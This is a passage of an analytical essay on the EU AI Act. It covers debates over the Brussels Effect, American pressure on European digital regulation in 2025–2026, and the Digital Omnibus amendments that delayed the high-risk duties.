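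Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for a machine that might injure its operator, but badly for a hiring program that marks applicants down slightly for a career break. Each rejection looks minor, but if most employers buy the program, the same people lose out repeatedly. Almada and Radu also object that private standards bodies and providers will decide what abstract legal requirements mean in software, with little public involvement. Countries that copied the Act would copy these faults. The EU was also pressing the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, to follow the same model in its AI treaty, which could make the faults harder to correct.

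The criticism of the Act's design is persuasive, but the danger of copying it abroad depends on a country's other laws. Inside the EU, the Act works alongside the GDPR and laws against discrimination. A country with similar protections could copy the Act and lose nothing. Almada and Radu's warning applies in full where those protections are missing, because lawmakers might pass a version of the Act and believe they had dealt with AI's effects on rights.

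### One approach among several

Crum disagrees with the forecast itself. He prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments facing an uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively. On this view, nobody sets the rules for everyone, and the EU should expect to learn from others as much as they learn from it.

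He gives several reasons why AI differs from the subjects of earlier digital laws. Privacy and defamation had long legal histories, but governments are still unsure what AI's main risks are. Companies may want regulation because customers won't trust AI on a company's word alone. The AI market may also turn out less concentrated than the market for internet platforms. And much of the Act is procedural and open-ended, and many of its detailed instruments were still unwritten in 2025.

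This last point is the strongest objection to Bradford's theory, since a company can't adopt a standard worldwide before it is finished. The point about concentration is weaker. It may hold for hiring software, but a few companies make the leading general-purpose models, and their decisions affect users everywhere. Crum himself places the two theories at different points on a spectrum, and the evidence so far supports his theory more for foreign laws than for model developers.

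Others are already planning for a Europe less able to set rules alone. The European Liberal Forum's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* argues that Europe must move from exporting regulation to "genuine governance", with its own strategic capability. ECDPM, a think tank on Europe's external relations, says the effect is evolving rather than dying, with Brussels working with other countries as equals. Because partners can refuse, this is a more modest ambition than Bradford's.

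In January 2025, the Centre for European Reform replied to the pessimists that Europe is still the world's largest importer of digital services and has relatively open markets.

Bradford has become more cautious. In her 2023 book *Digital Empires* she wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". By August 2025 she thought the effect could "at least partly" hold for AI, provided Europe withstood pressure from Washington and from its own companies. In 2026 she still insisted that companies must obey a market's rules or leave it, but observed that even the EU was reconsidering its commitment to rights-based digital rules.

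Later that year Bradford turned to a problem that her five conditions do not cover. On 12 June 2026 the White House sharply restricted foreign access to the American company Anthropic's most advanced models, and European businesses that had begun to rely on them lost access overnight. *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026) starts from this episode and argues that Europe should pursue technological sovereignty selectively because total independence is an illusion. Europe's market of hundreds of millions of people gives companies good reason to accept its rules, but they can't sell there if their own government forbids it.

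## American pressure on European digital law and the delay of the AI Act

On 5 February 2025, two weeks into Donald Trump's second term and five days before the Paris AI summit, Kauffmann published a column in Le Monde about how Europe should deal with him. She wrote that Europeans were watching in disbelief the "triumphal parade" of a new oligarchy of "tech bros" around the president. She told them to stop behaving like a rabbit caught in headlights and accept that they now lived in a different world.

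The column's headline asked whether Europe should treat the United States as an adversary. The question came from Olivier Schmitt, a professor of war studies in Denmark, who had also asked whether NATO was turning into the Warsaw Pact, the alliance in which Moscow imposed its will on the other members by force. Kauffmann called the headline question dizzying and said few European leaders would consider it, but she did not answer it. She plainly wanted Europeans to stay united, and she was scathing about Peter Mandelson, the incoming British ambassador to Washington, who had retracted his old insults of Trump on Fox News. She did not discuss the EU's digital laws.

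Le Monde addressed the American pressure in two unsigned editorials. On 7 January Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, accused Europe of institutionalising censorship and promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that restrict American companies. Three days later Le Monde urged the EU to stand up to him and to Elon Musk. Later that month, after Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres, Le Monde called for a response to the American "tech offensive". Both editorials state the newspaper's position, not necessarily Kauffmann's, although she sits on its editorial board, according to a Substack post by Somers.

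### From Vance's speech to the ban on Breton

The pressure began during the 2024 campaign, when Trump's running mate, JD Vance, suggested that Washington might withdraw its support for NATO if the EU punished Musk. Malingre and Ricard (2025), in *Face à Elon Musk et ses ingérences, les Européens désunis*, reported that Commission President von der Leyen had paused the investigations of Apple, Meta and Musk's platform X, hoping that flexible enforcement would soften Trump. A European source told them that the EU's digital regulation was "almost dead". This was premature, because EU regulators ordered X later in January to hand over information about its algorithm (The Nation, 2025).

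Comité Diplomatique ULB's *AI* recounts that at the Paris summit on 11 February, Vance called for AI rules that would not "strangle" the technology. He criticised two European laws by name, the DSA, which covers online content, and the GDPR. According to Worldcrunch's *Facing Trump and Silicon Valley, Europe Looks Weaker Than Ever*, Macron later said that over lunch at the White House that month, Vance talked only about digital regulation and why Europe should get rid of it.

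On 21 February Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules harm American companies. The White House's accompanying fact sheet singled out the DSA and the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, the DMA.

In April the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the DMA for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users either pay or consent to tracking. The White House called this extortion. The Guardian doubted that the fines would have much financial effect on either company, since Apple's revenue the year before was €344 billion, or about €500 million every 13 hours. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The same month, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose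 AI models, but the Commission still published the code in July.

On 27 July, at his Turnberry golf resort in Scotland, Trump reached a trade deal with von der Leyen that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. In a joint statement on 21 August the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not make platforms pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. It did not agree to change the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act. Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes or laws like the DSA and DMA, ending with "Show respect to America and our amazing Tech Companies or, consider the consequences!" He repeated the threat in September after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary antitrust law.

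In December, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA because its paid blue ticks misled users, its advertising archive was inadequate and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Luce (2025), in *Trump is choosing the broligarchs over his base*, thought the fine modest and reported the American reaction. Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that the days of censoring Americans online were over, and Vance accused the EU of "attacking American companies over garbage". On 16 December, the administration publicly named European companies on which it might impose restrictions or fees in retaliation, including SAP, Siemens, Spotify, Capgemini and Mistral. Institut Montaigne's *Toward European Digital Sovereignty* called this an "unprecedented level of targeting". The administration's complaint covered European taxes, fines and lawsuits in general. Mistral shared Washington's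 dislike of European regulation and had campaigned against the AI Act.

A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton from entering the United States, along with four people who work for groups opposing online hate and disinformation. Breton had overseen all three laws as a European commissioner until September 2024, but the American officials objected to his part in the DSA. They cited a public letter he sent in August 2024, just before Musk interviewed Trump live on X, in which he reminded Musk of his duties under the law. The letter was a bad mistake because it suggested that EU rules might govern what an American candidate said to American voters. The Commission said at the time that Breton had not cleared it with von der Leyen. Barring a former official over a letter is still an extraordinary penalty, and a warning to his successors that Washington may hold them personally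 responsible for enforcing the law.

### The American complaint

Washington's best evidence of unfair treatment is that five of the seven companies subject to the DMA are American: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The EU based the thresholds on size, but it knew which companies they would cover. Andreas Schwab, who steered the law through the European Parliament, said in 2021 that it should concentrate on the five biggest American firms. Fines rise with worldwide revenue, including revenue from customers with no connection to Europe. An American executive can reasonably ask whether Europe would have written the same law if the biggest companies had been French. Trump sees the law as protectionist, according to IRIS's *Trump, Brussels and the Digital Giants* (2025).

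The other two companies are China's ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the Dutch travel site Booking. Trump was therefore wrong to say in August that the rules let China's largest technology companies off completely. Enforcement has sometimes favoured American companies. Malingre and Ricard noted that von der Leyen spoke out when the Commission opened an investigation of TikTok over Romania's presidential election in December 2024, but kept quiet weeks later while Musk promoted a far-right party before a German election.

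The complaint fits the AI Act less well. The Act's rules for the most powerful models fall mainly on American developers, who make most of them. But its rules for high-risk systems apply to anyone who sells hiring or lending software in Europe, and to the European employers and banks that use it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), part of a larger package, the Digital Omnibus, that would also change the GDPR and several other data laws. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU separated the AI part and hurried it through before the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, while the other changes were still under negotiation in July.

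The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to technical standards, the detailed specifications that show companies how to comply. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were ready. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, would have begun twelve months after that confirmation. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives the latest possible start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

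The Parliament and the member governments turned the latest possible dates into fixed ones, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Companies now know exactly when the duties start, but job applicants must wait until December 2027 for the Act's protections even if the standards arrive early. The delay will also let more high-risk systems escape the duties, because the Act generally exempts those already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly.

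Legislators rejected the Commission's proposal to end companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI and to rely largely on governments to encourage training. Under the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies must still take steps to support such training, but they no longer have to guarantee a result. Lawmakers also narrowed the term "safety component", which decides whether AI in a product is high-risk, to exclude features that only add convenience or improve performance. They stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery and let the Commission set equivalent requirements under machinery law.

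They also added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for this purpose, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards and from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images. A user breaks it only by setting out to make them. For images of adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, so it excludes cartoons. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Parliament passed the whole text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old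 deadline.

The timetable now combines the new dates with those that legislators left alone:

| Start date | Duties | Change made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans, such as social scoring; staff training in AI | Training duty softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot; labelling deepfakes; Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | None |
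| 2 December 2026 | Ban on sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI content by generators already on sale before August 2026 | New ban; extra time for marking |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Delayed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products | Delayed by 12 months |

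The duties in the first three rows had begun by 2 August 2026, and the amended law set 2 December as the start of the new ban and the deadline for marking. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide by the law firm COBALT, warns companies not to overlook the transparency duties just because the deadlines for other duties have moved.

### Did Washington cause the delay?

There are good reasons to suspect that American pressure contributed to the delay. The proposal came nine months after Vance's speech and three months after the joint statement on trade. That November, the Financial Times reported that EU officials had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. American companies also lobbied hard. Meta alone has met members of the three groups furthest to the right in the European Parliament at least 55 times since mid-2024, and those groups supported the Omnibus.

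But the changes do not match Washington's complaints well, so placating Trump was probably not the EU's main aim. Trump and Vance complained most about the DSA and the DMA, and the Omnibus amended neither. The US mission had also objected to the AI Act's code for general-purpose models, but the EU did not delay the duties the code is based on. It postponed the high-risk duties, which burden many European companies, and added a ban prompted by one of Musk's products.

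European companies and governments had also asked for this delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had already asked for a pause. In September Draghi called for suspending the high-risk duties, and France and Germany backed a one-year delay of those duties the day before the Commission's proposal.

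The standards were also late. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, and they missed that date and later ones. In the new regulation's preamble, the EU blames this and the slow creation of national authorities for a burden "heavier than expected". Legislators would be unlikely to write that they were giving in to Trump, so their stated reason is weak evidence of their motive, but the missed deadlines are documented. Had the Act not been delayed, companies would have faced legal duties in August 2026 without the specifications meant to explain them.

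The European Commission gave competitiveness and lighter burdens as its wider reasons. The Council traces this agenda to a request from EU leaders in October 2024, before Trump's election. The Commission adopted its programme for simplifying EU law on 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, so officials must have drafted it earlier. But a general wish to cut paperwork doesn't explain why the Commission refused to pause the AI Act in July and then proposed a delay in November. The trade deal, Draghi's speech and further delays to the standards all came between those months, and the dates alone are not enough to separate their effects.

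The late standards and the European requests were probably enough to cause a delay on their own. American pressure may have led the Commission to agree sooner or to a longer delay, but its influence is easier to see in the investigations paused in January 2025 than in the AI Act.

### Four ways to respond

The events of August 2025 strongly support holding firm. The EU accepted a 15% tariff and promised to discuss digital barriers, but was threatened again within four days. Velliet (2026) argues that any retreat would weaken the EU's credibility and encourage instability. Social Europe's *Europe Must Abandon Appeasement and Confront Trump's Hostile America* goes further. It answers yes to Schmitt's question of whether the United States is now an adversary, and argues that concessions have only convinced Trump's circle that it can ignore Europe, including over Ukraine. The Centre for European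 Reform expected the laws to survive because they had broad support, particularly in the Parliament, which would have to approve any repeal.

*Reining in the US 'tech-industrial complex'* (2025), published by the EU's security research institute, EUISS, adds that the administration has shown little willingness to defend the technology giants in disputes with national authorities. It concludes that Europe therefore has room to stand its ground while still cooperating with Washington, and even with the companies, where their interests coincide. The later threats of December 2025 make that assessment look optimistic.

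Those who favour concessions can point to what Europe could lose. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would cost about €5.3 billion a year, over six times the combined fines on Apple, Meta and X in 2025. The fines are a poor measure of the laws' worth, since competition and safer platforms matter much more. But tariffs would fall on carmakers and farmers, whom the digital laws don't target, and Malingre and Ricard reported that governments also feared for American help to Ukraine. In Institut Montaigne's *Trump's World*, an interviewee warns against symbolic retaliation with poorly anticipated consequences, partly because member states differ in their attitude to Trump. Slower enforcement in return for a firm security commitment could be a sensible bargain, but Trump has not treated his bargains as final.

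Simplifying the law for Europe's own reasons avoids that problem because it requires nothing from him. Companies should not have to guess what a duty requires, and the AI Act's supporters gain little from enforcing it badly. But people a hiring program unfairly rejects will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months, and each postponement makes the next one easier to request. The standards bodies have until December 2027 to show that the delay was meant to give them time for their work. If they miss that date too, the EU will have to choose between delaying again and enforcing duties that are still unclear.

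None of these courses changes the dependence that makes American threats effective. La Grande Conversation says this dependence extends from semiconductors and data storage to computing power, and argues that Trump has turned an old and accepted imbalance into a political weapon. In February, European officials and experts said in Foreign Policy's *Europe Is Decoupling From U.S. Tech* (2026) that Washington might cut off digital services to extract concessions. Four months later, Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models, an episode Puel uses to argue for selective sovereignty. Brookings' *Will Donald Trump make European tech great again?* (2025) warned that American firms could also lose customers who no longer see the United States as a neutral steward of technology.

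The Commission responded in June 2026 with its Tech Sovereignty Package, which it had planned around a law to expand European cloud and AI computing and a second Chips Act to support semiconductor production. European suppliers would give governments an alternative if Washington cut off a service, making its threats less frightening. But data centres and chip factories take years to build, and EU members disagree about how far to favour European suppliers. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The path to digital autonomy* describes France as the strongest advocate of "Buy European" rules and others as more critical. It concludes that Europe relies too heavily on American technology to be content with its position but cannot agree on how to change it.

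The EU also joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips and AI. Atlantico's *Pax Silica* (2026) calls this the acceptance of a structural dependence, which is too harsh because Europe cannot yet make the most advanced AI chips and has to buy them from someone. A hospital could protect its records from an American order to suspend its account by moving them to a European cloud company, but that company would still need Washington's permission to buy the processors for its data centres.
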